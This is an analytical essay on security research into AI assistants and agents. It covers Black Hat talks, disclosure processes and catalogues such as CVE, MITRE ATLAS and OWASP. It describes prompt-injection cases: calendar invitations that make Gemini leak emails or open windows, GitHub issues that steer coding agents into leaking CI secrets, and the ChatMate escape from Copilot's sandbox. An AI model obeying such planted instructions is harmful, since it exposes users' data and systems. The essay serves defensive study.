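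Like stage demonstrations, papers of this kind can show that an attack is possible without showing how often it works. The success rate is harder to establish later when the target is a live product. After Google deployed its fixes, outsiders could no longer repeat the experiment on the version that Nassi and colleagues had attacked.

Their argument that industry underestimates the danger also calls for caution. They cite Microsoft's interviews and Grosse and colleagues' first survey, but both came before ChatGPT, so the participants were not giving views on assistants like Gemini.

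### From the model to the tools around it

The attacks on Bing Chat did most of their damage through the text the model produced. Later speakers focused more on the actions a model's instructions could trigger. One example is the 2025 Black Hat talk "From Prompts to Pwns", by researchers at the chip maker Nvidia. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Becca Lynch reported that an automatic mode in the code editor Cursor let its agents run command files on a user's computer without explicit permission. Anyone who could influence the agent could then have reached the programmer's computer.

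Nvidia had told Cursor's maker, Anysphere, about the problem in May, and Anysphere responded by letting users disable the automatic mode. The model was still as easy to influence as before, but users could limit the consequences if they knew that the setting existed and why it mattered.

A year later Elad Meged, of the security company Novee, attacked coding agents that run unattended inside the automated systems that test and publish software. These systems hold passwords and digital keys, which programmers call secrets. Meged aimed to steal the secrets and run his own commands. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single untrusted issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could start the attack. An issue is a comment or bug report, and a stranger can usually submit one on a public project.

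Meged found a similar mistake in agents from three companies. One stage of the software approved something as safe, and a later stage gave it more power than that approval covered. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes how the mistake appeared in each product.

| Agent | Where the trust went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | A check passed a piece of text as harmless, but a later program took it as the location of something to run | Patches for three flaws, each of which Meged found after the previous fix |
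| Google's Gemini CLI | Google removed secrets from one process, which could still read them from the process that had started it | A severity score of 10 out of 10 and a new trust model |
| OpenAI's Codex | A run with more privileges trusted instructions that an earlier, less privileged run had left behind | Separate, isolated jobs |

Adding checks may not be enough to protect an agent. Claude Code's software already applied 23 checks to commands. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, Meged still extracted secrets through other commands. The software approved these automatically because they only read data, but read access is enough to steal a password.

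Meged tested the agents on the vendors' own projects with the default settings, so the companies couldn't blame careless customers. He advised practitioners to "read the defaults, not the documentation". Witts reports that the vendors have since patched all the flaws. Most of the public detail comes from Novee or from journalists who covered its research, so outsiders have had less chance to check it than to check Nassi's paper. But the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. Arent (2026) also records in *Black Hat USA 2026*, his notes from the conference, that Meged broke the official tools of all three companies.

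Other accounts of the 2026 conference suggest that this talk was part of a wider change. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, Wysopal (2026) writes that several of the talks he remembered best examined where an agent's reasoning turns into an action. He is on Black Hat's review board and co-founded Veracode, a software security company. He asks the same questions about agents that he has asked about other software for years, such as where untrusted data enters and how much authority each component has. Straiker (2026), an AI security company, used the phrase "the framework itself is the vulnerability" to sum up a different briefing.

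Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) describes "harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it works, as being everywhere at the conference. It also criticizes how little attention went to the people who supervise agents and approve their actions. That is a serious omission if companies follow Google in relying partly on users to confirm an assistant's proposed actions.

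### Escaping an assistant's sandbox

In 2026, Ori Lahav and Dan Avraham of Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of the data security company Rubrik, went further into the surrounding software with ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet, and it runs them in a sandbox meant to contain any harm. The researchers aimed to break out of the sandbox and take part in another user's session.

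*ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that required an employee to upload a malicious document. According to the talk's abstract, the attack got past the model's safety filter, took control of the sandbox and escaped to the computer underneath. From there the attacker could send prompts to Copilot and read the answers, which exposed the victim's e-mails, calendar and files. Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution", after remote code execution, the standard term for running programs on somebody else's computer.

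In June, about two months before the talk, Microsoft fixed the flaw that allowed the escape and credited Lahav with finding it. Callahan (2026) puts the reward at $48,000. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The affected cloud service runs customers' programs in containers, which are isolated packages of software. An attacker who could already run a certain kind of container could break out of it and take over the host machine.

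Microsoft's advisory doesn't mention Copilot, language models or AI. Microsoft also scored the flaw as needing no action by a user, whereas ChatMate depended on somebody uploading a document. The score therefore describes the flaw in the cloud service and not the complete attack. Microsoft knew of no real attacks that used the flaw and rated future ones as unlikely.

Rubrik's own account, *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), is more dramatic. It describes the attack as nearly impossible to detect and relatively easy to carry out. The attack may have been easy for the victim to set off, but finding the several weaknesses it chained together was harder, and Lahav has more than two decades of experience in such work. Fiehler also suggests that the same chain could in theory reach other companies' assistants. That seems doubtful, because an assistant that doesn't run on the affected Microsoft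 service wouldn't have this flaw, though it might have a similar one.

In 2025 Nassi and colleagues wrote that applications built on language models were more vulnerable to malicious prompts than to traditional exploits of memory errors. ChatMate shows that an attacker can combine a malicious prompt with a traditional software flaw. Lahav and Avraham used a prompt to get in and a file-path flaw in Microsoft's service to get out. Because that flaw didn't involve memory, ChatMate doesn't test the comparison Nassi and colleagues made.

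### Whether such attacks are still adversarial machine learning

Container escapes are much older than language models. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) presents ChatMate as an example of familiar techniques with broader consequences. Vassilev and colleagues would classify the escape under traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, because it doesn't exploit anything a model has learned from data.

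One way to apply this rule is to imagine an ordinary program in the model's place and ask whether the weakness would remain. An ordinary calendar program only displays an event's title, so Nassi's attack would fail. The attack works because language models are trained to follow instructions but can't reliably distinguish a user's from an attacker's. The flaw in Microsoft's cloud service would remain, because any program in a suitable container could exploit it, even if no language model was involved.

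The Gemini CLI leak is also an ordinary software flaw, since any program running in the leaking process could have read the secrets. Codex is harder to classify. Its two runs shared a workspace, a familiar mistake in software that handles different levels of privilege. But an attacker could exploit this by leaving written instructions, because the second run included a model that would follow them. It makes sense to record the Codex case as both an isolation failure and a prompt injection.

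The model made ChatMate more convenient for the attacker, who could question Copilot in plain language and let it find the interesting files instead of searching a stolen mailbox by hand. That is a good reason to limit what an assistant can retrieve. But the container escape was still not an attack on machine learning, because Copilot was working as designed when it answered the attacker, who had stolen another user's access.

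Conference organisers have no reason to separate the two as strictly as NIST does. A company that runs an assistant needs to hear about both, and a briefing limited to the model's part in ChatMate would have covered little more than a document with hidden instructions. For defenders, though, the distinction determines what a fix achieves. Microsoft's patch closed this way out of the sandbox, but it didn't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions, so the same kind of document might work again for someone who found another way out. Better training could have kept the document from starting the attack, but it would have left the cloud service open to anyone who could run the right container.

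## From conference talk to patch, catalogue and rule

Microsoft could fix the flaw that let ChatMate out of the sandbox because it was a programming error. A programmer can find such an error, correct it and rerun the attack to check that it fails. A model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions comes from the same training that makes the model useful, so a programmer can't remove it by correcting a line of code. But researchers report both kinds of problem through the same process, which software companies developed long before language models.

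### From a private report to a public record

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report to the product's maker. The maker tries to reproduce the attack, then either repairs the product or explains why it won't. Many companies also pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. If the problem counts as a vulnerability, an organisation authorised by the CVE programme gives it a number and publishes a short record, often with a severity score from 0 to 10. The researcher then publishes the details, sometimes in a conference talk.

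A flaw in GitLab, a product for storing and discussing program code, went through most of these steps. According to the record in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, an attacker could use prompt injection to copy the contents of a private issue. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bounty programme. The record lists the affected versions, so a customer running version 17.8.1 can see that 17.8.2 fixes the problem.

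Customers of a hosted assistant such as Copilot or Gemini have no version number to look up, since the company updates the service for everyone. They can learn from a CVE record that the service was vulnerable for a time, but they have no patch to install themselves.

A fix may also take several attempts. The security company Aim found EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers take data from Microsoft's Copilot. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix it that April but discovered related problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished before publishing. The delay protected Copilot's users, but it also kept the flaw from other vendors. Aim's Gruss feared that the same attack might work on their agents, and he hoped that publication would make them "wake up".

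MITRE can issue a CVE number as a last resort if a company has no authority to issue one, or if somebody successfully disputes the company's decision. That helps a researcher only if the problem counts as a vulnerability, and companies and researchers often disagree about this.

### When the vendor says no

John Russell reported four problems in Copilot to Microsoft. He could get round its limits on uploaded files, run commands in its sandbox and make it reveal its hidden instructions. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as replying that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to TecnetOne's summary, Microsoft reasoned that the attacks crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave nobody access to data they weren't entitled to see.

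A week later Microsoft patched Reprompt, another Copilot attack. If a victim clicked one link, an attacker could steal their files and conversation history, even after the victim closed Copilot.

Google makes a similar distinction. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company left jailbreaks out of its original programme. They typically affect only the session of the person who types them. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first person to report a bug gets paid. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two kinds of prompt injection that qualify under a newer programme. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of somebody's e-mail to the attacker.

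| Reported problem | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing hidden instructions, evading upload limits, running commands in the user's own sandbox | Microsoft | Not a vulnerability |
| Stealing Copilot data after one click (Reprompt) | Microsoft | Patch |
| Jailbreaks | Google | No bounty in the original programme |
| Injected text that unlocks a door or leaks e-mail | Google | Bounty |

Both companies seem to reserve "vulnerability" for attacks that harm somebody other than the person typing. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it can fail when a company judges each report separately. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes how researchers at the security company Varonis combined three flaws, none very worrying alone, into a way of stealing data. Microsoft rated the combination critical and assigned it CVE-2026-42824. ChatMate also involved taking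 control of a sandbox before escaping from it. If a company dismisses a sandbox report because no other user was at risk, it may overlook the first step of a serious attack.

### Why a tendency is hard to patch

Even when a vendor accepts a report, its fix may only make the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose that a model follows a certain hidden instruction in half of all attempts, and that retraining reduces this to 5%. By the same calculation as for recorded demonstrations, the chance of at least one success in 14 attempts is then 51%. An attacker who can send 14 invitations therefore has about the same chance of success as one who sent a single invitation before the retraining. Correcting a faulty file path, by contrast, stops the attack however many times it is tried.

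The attacker can also change the wording. Nassi's team attacked Gemini through the calendar, and Information Security Buzz reports that the security company Miggo found a separate flaw there, which Google also fixed. Miggo warned that it wasn't an isolated case, and Oliver Simonnet of the company CultureAI said that nobody had solved prompt injection at a fundamental level. Microsoft has also had to repair Copilot repeatedly. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, describes a flaw that Varonis found partly by questioning Copilot about itself. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

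The usual severity scores also suit these attacks poorly. They account for how complex an attack is and whether a user has to do something, but not for how often the attack works. An injection that works once in 50 attempts could therefore get the same score as one that works every time.

### What the CVE programme has decided so far

The CVE programme is still working out which AI flaws should get a CVE number. The programme's working group on AI began in August 2024, according to Zafran, a security company. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The playbook covered prompt injection and model files that run an attacker's code, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members wanted clearer guidance on the difference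 between a vulnerability and a weakness.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product, whereas a weakness is a general type of mistake. MITRE lists weaknesses in a separate catalogue called CWE, where prompt injection is number 1427. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, links 29 vulnerabilities to this weakness in its copy of the entry. The number of CVE records that involve prompt injection is probably higher, because a company can classify such an attack under a different type of mistake, as Microsoft did when it recorded ChatMate as a container escape.

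The playbook's emphasis on applications fits how vendors behave. GitLab could restrict what its assistant sent out, and a customer could check whether the restriction was in place. But if the same model misbehaved in 100 applications, it isn't clear whether to assign one CVE number, 100 or none. A single number wouldn't show which products were still exposed, and 100 would make one tendency of the model look like 100 separate mistakes.

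Unclear cases also compete for attention with a growing number of ordinary ones. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI tools for finding flaws had increased the work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning numbers. For AI-assisted research, the program recommends assigning a number to every public disclosure that meets its criteria, however minor the flaw, and recording the configuration under which an attack works. For an assistant, that might include whether the calendar accepts invitations from strangers.

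### MITRE ATLAS

A CVE record covers one flaw in one product, while ATLAS, also run by MITRE, catalogues attack methods that might work against many products. MITRE launched ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other companies, according to a guide from BUBT, a university in Bangladesh. It was originally called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of methods used in ordinary computer intrusions, so security teams already knew the format.

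In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal in one step of an intrusion, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. A case study lists the steps of a documented attack and the technique used in each.

People outside MITRE can propose new techniques and case studies. MITRE (2023) says it draws on both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security testers, so a technique can be included even if no criminal has used it. In one early case study of a real crime, attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's face recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million.

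Since 2025, MITRE has graded techniques by the evidence for them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" techniques as those that have worked in a research or academic setting. Another grade is "demonstrated". Cunningham and Dotter of MITRE wrote in a 2026 post, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, that users can now filter the catalogue by grade. A company with little time could start with the techniques that have the strongest evidence.

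ATLAS has grown quickly, as counts from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), MITRE's later updates and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* show.

| Count | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30, plus 17 sub-techniques | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66, plus 46 sub-techniques | 33 |
| EC-Council's more recent count | 16 | 178, probably including sub-techniques | 68 |

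The number of case studies rose from 15 to 33 in four years, then to 68 in roughly one more year at most. Cunningham and Dotter write that MITRE had made it easier to submit material and had begun to update the catalogue every month, so the increase doesn't show that attacks doubled in that year. EC-Council calls all 68 cases "real-world", which a reader might take to mean crimes, but ATLAS also accepts demonstrations.

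Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns agents. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 14 agent techniques from work with Zenity, Black Hat speaker Michael Bargury's company. Zenity says it later contributed to AML.T0096, which covers attackers who abuse an AI service's ordinary interface to stay hidden. Such attackers may not exploit anything a model has learned, so ATLAS includes some attacks that Vassilev and colleagues would leave to ordinary cybersecurity.

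Zenity sells protection for agents, so it benefits when customers see agents as a separate source of danger. But it was one of many contributors. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including JPMorganChase, Lloyds and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, which are more likely to be victims of attacks than to sell protection against them.

Security teams also use the catalogue to label attacks they find. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When a user clicked a button, the prompt instructed their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft labelled the injection AML.T0051 and the planting of information in the assistant's memory AML.T0080. The attackers were apparently ordinary businesses that wanted assistants to recommend them more favourably.

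### The OWASP lists

Someone building an assistant may have little use for a catalogue of 178 techniques. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the ten problems developers should deal with first. At the beginning of August 2026, it replaced the 2025 edition of its list for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the new rankings of several entries.

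| Entry | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |

Excessive agency means an application can do more than it needs to, so a mistaken or manipulated model can cause more damage. Unbounded consumption covers the energy-latency attacks described earlier and model extraction through unlimited queries. Since the numbering changes, a company that says it has dealt with "number six" needs to give the year.

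Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the project tested practitioners' judgment against thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition. The final order reflects more than incident counts. Prompt injection would not be in the top ten on incidents alone, but practitioners put it first for the third time in a row.

OWASP says few successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the records would look the same if attackers rarely tried it. The count may also miss some attacks. If an injected instruction makes an assistant leak a contract, the victim may notice only the leak and report it as information disclosure. A low count is therefore weak evidence of whether prompt injection is a serious threat.

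The disagreement is reversed for misinformation, which is among the most frequent problems in the incident records but ranks only seventh on the list. Invicti, a security company, considers even that ranking too cautious. Many misinformation cases involve no attacker, because a model can invent facts on its own, so the list covers more than adversarial machine learning. The votes and the incident records agree most closely on excessive agency. Bargury, whom OWASP quotes as a supporter of the project, says companies should therefore start there.

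OWASP has a separate list for agents, with entries labelled ASI. OWASP (2025) released it that December after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. SecurityInfoWatch's *OWASP Releases First Top 10 List Targeting Security Risks* (2025) reports that an expert board reviewed it. OWASP (2025) says in a post introducing the list that it wrote the entries in response to incidents. For ASI01, agent goal hijack, it cites hidden prompts that made assistants quietly send out data.

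Companies soon began using the numbers in their marketing. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches the security company's own product to ASI02 (tool misuse and exploitation), ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse) and several other entries. Customers can use these matches to compare products, but a match doesn't show how well a product works.

### One calendar invitation in three schemes

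Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini with a calendar invitation that made the assistant leak the victim's e-mails in one version and open a window in another.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Leaking e-mails | Opening a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The attacker's goal | NISTAML.015, under privacy | NISTAML.015, under integrity |
| ATLAS | Each step of the intrusion | AML.T0051, followed by exfiltration | AML.T0051, followed by impact |
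| OWASP, language models (2026) | The weakness in the application | Numbers 1, 2 and 3 | Numbers 1 and 3 |
| OWASP, agents | The weakness in the agent | ASI01 and ASI02 | ASI01 and ASI02 |

An incident report that uses the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues can distinguish theft of information from interference with the victim's home, as long as it includes the attacker's goal as well as the attack's ID number. But the taxonomy has no separate category for physical danger. Its entry for compromising connected resources, NISTAML.039, comes under privacy, and an attacker can open a window without revealing any information. A defender also can't tell from NISTAML.015 that the text arrived through a calendar.

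ATLAS is better for following the attack from beginning to end. The stranger finds the victim's address (reconnaissance), sends the invitation (initial access) and gets the model to read the instruction (execution, AML.T0051). The next step is data theft (exfiltration) in the e-mail version and the damage itself (impact) in the window version. If the instruction also told the assistant to remember it for later sessions, the defender would add AML.T0080. The company could try to stop the attack at each step, for example by refusing invitations from strangers, keeping event titles away from the main model, or preventing the calendar from triggering the home controls. A list of steps is less useful for judging how bad the result would be, since switching off a light and opening a ground-floor window at night could have the same labels.

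OWASP's entries are the most useful to the developer. Prompt injection is why the assistant obeyed, and excessive agency is why obeying mattered so much. An assistant that can read the calendar but can't control the windows would still be vulnerable to prompt injection, but the attacker would gain much less. Like Vassilev and colleagues, OWASP recommends designing the application on the assumption that some injections will succeed. However, its entries don't distinguish a jealous spouse from a criminal who sends a million invitations, though the two call for quite different precautions.

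A thorough incident report would use all three schemes, which is easier now that OWASP links its 2026 entries to NIST, ATLAS and CWE. The report would still have to state separately how often the attack worked and which settings it relied on.

### Which entries can be traced to talks

Proof Pudding is the clearest example of an attack moving from a talk to a catalogue. It was presented at DerbyCon, received a CVE number and became a case study in ATLAS.

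Some people have also contributed to both Black Hat and the catalogues. Hyrum Anderson spoke at the conference in 2017 and later co-wrote NIST's taxonomy. MITRE credits Zenity with helping to develop ATLAS's agent techniques, a year after Zenity's Bargury gave talks about Copilot at Black Hat. The conference and the catalogues therefore drew on the same expertise, but this doesn't show that the talks led to the entries, because Zenity could have offered MITRE the same techniques without speaking at Black Hat.

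Sometimes only the timing suggests a link. MITRE's CWE entry on prompt injection includes parts of two proposals that outsiders submitted in 2023. One arrived on 27 March, a month after Greshake's preprint, and the other on 22 August, shortly after the Black Hat talk. The submitters may well have known the research, but by then many people were experimenting with prompt injection. The link is equally uncertain for ASI01, which OWASP published four months after Nassi's talk and which describes that kind of attack well.

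The talks at Black Hat and DEF CON in summer 2026 can't have affected the ranking in that year's OWASP list, because OWASP's page for the list (2026) is dated 3 August, two days before the Black Hat briefings began. Contributors may, however, have known some of the research from earlier publications or private reports. In the September announcement, Scott Clinton, who chairs the project, said that what he and his colleagues saw at the two conferences "reinforces the need" for practical guidance.

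### Law and standards

The older classes of attack now appear in European law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to take measures against attacks where appropriate. It names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, and also covers attacks on confidentiality.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

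Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but a regulator could probably still include it, because the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a malicious invitation fits that description. The usual defence against adversarial examples is to make the model more robust, whereas OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is to limit what the application can do. A maker that tested only the model could therefore miss the more useful precaution.

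Vassilev and colleagues intend other standards and practice guides to draw on NIST's taxonomy. But they state that it creates no legal requirement or defence, so following it doesn't by itself protect a company from liability. They also don't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the organisation and the use. Even a company that classifies every attack on its assistant correctly must therefore decide for itself whether the assistant should control the windows.

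## Which threats get attention, and how far conferences cause it

A company that decides for itself how much risk to accept will probably start with the threats its staff have heard about. Staff who went to Las Vegas in August 2026 will have heard a lot about AI agents. Two security companies counted the talks there, and both found that AI was the leading subject.

### How many talks were about AI

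Semgrep collected 2,295 talks from the 2025 and 2026 programmes of Black Hat, BSidesLV and DEF CON, and checked each one against the same 27 topics, allowing more than one topic per talk. AI was already the most common topic in 2025, and its share rose by ten percentage points in 2026. Semgrep also searched the AI talks for words about attack and defence.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and offence | 23 | 47 |
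| AI and defence | 19 | 17 |

The three programmes together grew by only about 4%, so their size doesn't explain the doubling. But these counts cover few of the AI talks. DEF CON alone had 105 talks in 2025 with AI as a primary theme, while the first column adds up to 42. Presumably only talks with clearly one-sided wording were counted. Among those, the share about offence rose from 55% to 73%. If the talks were random draws, chance would produce a shift at least that large about one time in twenty, so the shift towards offence is believable, but the exact doubling is unreliable.

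"AI and offence" also combines talks on attacking AI systems, such as hijacking a mail assistant, with talks on using AI offensively, such as finding flaws in a browser with a language model. The count can't show which of the two grew.

Amanda Rousseau of Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents, made a separate count a week before the conference. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), she judged 35 of 121 Black Hat briefings (29%) directly relevant to AI security, AI red teaming or attacks that use language models. Black Hat announced only "over 100" briefings, which is consistent with 121 but doesn't confirm it. Her broad definition includes a flaw in a cryptocurrency hardware wallet because the researchers had used AI to exploit it.

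Both companies benefit if customers worry about AI, and Semgrep sponsored all three events, but anyone can repeat their counts from the public programmes. *BHStats* (Cohen, 2026) already lists 1,143 Black Hat sessions from the official schedules of 2016 to 2026, collected for an unrelated project on speakers' nationality. These average 104 a year, and the programme has not grown much, so more talks on AI must mean fewer talks without it. Coverage of any particular older subject need not fall, because a talk on finding browser flaws with AI still covers browser flaws.

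Semgrep found fewer talks on two older subjects, data privacy and connected devices, at all three conferences. Forrester (2026) also thought that industrial systems, connected devices and phones got far less attention at Black Hat than AI did. A year earlier, Forrester's *Black Hat 2025* (2025) had called protecting industrial systems and connected devices a popular topic, and cited the company's own data that connected devices were consistently a top target. Attackers are unlikely to have lost interest in these devices within a year, so the change in attention probably wasn't caused by a change in attacks.

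### Attack classes in papers, talks and incidents

Neither company sorted the talks by class of attack, but three lists allow a rough hand count. Talks on attacking or protecting AI systems, excluding those that only use AI as a tool, make up 5 of the 14 AI entries that tl;dr sec collected for Black Hat 2024, 9 of the 93 sessions in conference-intel.pages.dev's *Black Hat USA 2025*, and 15 of the 29 talks from 2026 that Rousseau names.

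All three lists are incomplete. The 2024 list, for example, omits Michael Bargury's talks on Copilot. Sorting talks by their abstracts or short summaries also involves some guesswork, so the zeros in the table are more informative than the exact values of the larger counts.

No single source covers the academic papers on every class of attack. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) called evasion the most-studied attack. Grosse and colleagues later listed six heavily studied attacks, including property inference, which reveals facts about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients who smoke. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) covers 932 papers on language models published from 2023 to the first half of 2026.

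The incident column combines Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey of 139 practitioners, the CVE records that CIRCL links to prompt injection, and OWASP's incident data, all from earlier sections.

| Attack class | Academic research | Black Hat talks, 2024–2026 | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Most-studied class in 2020 | 0 | 3 reports from 139 practitioners, 2 of them doubtful |
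| Poisoning and backdoors | Among the six most studied | 1 | 2 reports from 139 practitioners |
| Membership and property inference | Among the six most studied | 0 | No reports from 139 practitioners |
| Model extraction | Among the six most studied | 0 | No reports from 139 practitioners |
| Prompt injection and agent flaws | Included in the 932 papers | 20 | 29 CVE records, but too few incidents for OWASP's top ten |
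| Flaws in software around the model | Mostly left to ordinary security research | 8 | At least one large campaign |

Prompt injection and agent flaws share a row because most of the recent talks cover both. The campaign in the last row is ShadowRay 2.0, which Oligo Security presented in 2026. Attackers took over clusters of computers running AI software and used them to find and infect other clusters.

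Evasion is the attack most clearly under-represented at Black Hat. Spammers and phishers use it every day, and Apruzzese and colleagues found examples in a commercial phishing detector within one month. Part of the gap comes from how talks are labelled. The 2025 programme included a talk on blinding the software that monitors Windows computers for intruders, but such talks are usually classed as endpoint security, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

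Academic papers have the opposite problem, since many study evasion in a form that attackers may seldom use. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that evasion papers start at the moment of exploitation, although a real attacker has to get access first and may be noticed while doing so. It also shows that simple detection techniques can stop some published attacks before they start. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also doubts that gradient methods reflect practical attacks, but it cites Apruzzese's work for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

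Prompt injection and agent flaws take up 20 of the 29 talks in the table. Security briefings are supposed to warn people early, so the small number of recorded incidents makes that share excessive only if the attacks never arrive, and a few have. Rousseau's preview describes one at the games company Roblox, where a hidden instruction in a GitHub issue got Claude Code to upload company credentials to a public page. The company's monitoring software did not detect this, and its engineers later built several layers of protection around Claude Code.

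The academic figures are also biased. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* takes its papers from a database whose inclusion rules are unpublished, and it counts only attacks on finished models, so it can't show how much researchers study poisoning. It argues that any bias in the database would favour popular subjects and make neglected ones look better covered than they are. That is likely, but a database whose editors sought out unusual attacks would have the opposite bias.

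Academics also publish more attacks than defences, so showmanship alone can't explain Black Hat's preference for attacks. According to *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a 2024 survey of ways to extract a neural network through physical side channels, such as its power consumption, cites 70 papers on attacks and 16 on defences. The imbalance is not universal. A survey of explainable machine learning published the same year cites 50 attack papers and 68 defence papers.

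### What incident records leave out

The zeros for inference and extraction in the incident column are weak evidence that nobody carries out these attacks. An attack enters a database only if somebody notices it and somebody makes it public:

recorded incidents = attacks × share noticed × share reported

Suppose that there are 1,000 membership inference attacks in a year and 100 frauds with a cloned voice. A company notices only one in 1,000 of the inference attacks, because they look like ordinary queries, while victims notice 90% of the frauds. If a tenth of the noticed cases become public, the expected numbers are

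inference: 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1
fraud: 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9

The database would contain about nine frauds and probably no inference attacks, even though inference attacks were ten times as common. These figures are invented, but any attack that leaves the victim's system working normally is undercounted in the same way.

Databases also differ in what they count. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines whether AI companies' rules for reporting flaws match academic research and real incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can contribute. The database covers discrimination and misinformation as well as break-ins, so most of its categories don't correspond to attack classes. The researchers kept only the 320 incidents they could link to 47 AI vendors. That choice suits a study of vendors' policies, but it would miss the poisoning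 of a spam filter that a company built for itself.

Even a victim who notices the damage may not call it an attack. One practitioner in the 2022 survey said that a single family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one, and the company had to change its deployment plans. The practitioner blamed a badly configured filter and said that it was "not an attack". That may well be right, but deliberate poisoning could have caused the same result.

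Researchers can avoid some of these problems by searching for attacks themselves instead of waiting for victims to report them. The programme of a June 2026 meeting, published by Stanford (2026), includes a study by Giancarlo Pellegrino of the research centre CISPA on how common indirect prompt injection is outside research settings. Such a search can find hidden instructions that no victim noticed, but finding them doesn't show that an attack succeeded.

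### Why some threats make better talks

Talks on inference attacks may be rare because the attacks are dull to watch. A researcher who breaks out of ChatGPT's sandbox can show the audience a stolen file, but membership inference produces only a number, such as the likelihood ratio of 20 in the earlier example, which the speaker then has to explain.

But Black Hat does accept slow and statistical work. Its 2025 programme included a randomised trial with more than 19,000 hospital employees, which found that training people with fake phishing e-mails reduced their clicks by only 1.7%. Researchers from Virginia Tech created 1,400 fake identities, enrolled them with candidates in the 2024 US elections and tracked what happened to the data until six months after the vote. Neither talk depended on a dramatic moment on stage. Both covered subjects that most of the audience already knew, though. The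 phishing study also showed that a product many companies buy hardly works, and far fewer companies would be interested in an inference attack on a medical model.

A famous target probably helps too. The 2026 talks on AI included attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Code, and one talk's title gave its target as the shopping assistant of an unnamed "Top 3 US Retailer". This preference is reasonable because a flaw in a product with many users can do more harm. Fame isn't essential, though, as the 2025 programme had talks on smart tractors and electric scooters.

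The absence of evasion is the most useful case for comparing these explanations. Evading a detector is easy to demonstrate, the Cylance bypass showed that a well-known product can be the target, and vendors would be happy to sell a better detector. These factors can't explain why the subject disappeared from the AI talks, but a lack of novelty can. Phishers who blur a logo or misspell "password" are doing what they did years ago. Black Hat asks applicants what is new, and an attack can stay common for decades without giving them anything new to present.

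An old subject can keep getting attention if someone keeps finding new versions of the attack. In 2025, James Kettle of PortSwigger presented his fourth year of research on a single weakness in how web servers separate requests. He argued that the industry had patched its scanning tools but not the weakness. The emphasis on novelty still favours new problems over unsolved ones. Fowler (2026), in *AI agents are teaming up. People should too*, quotes Alissa Abdullah, Mastercard's deputy chief security officer, as saying at the conference that many organisations were "still dealing with baseline problems".

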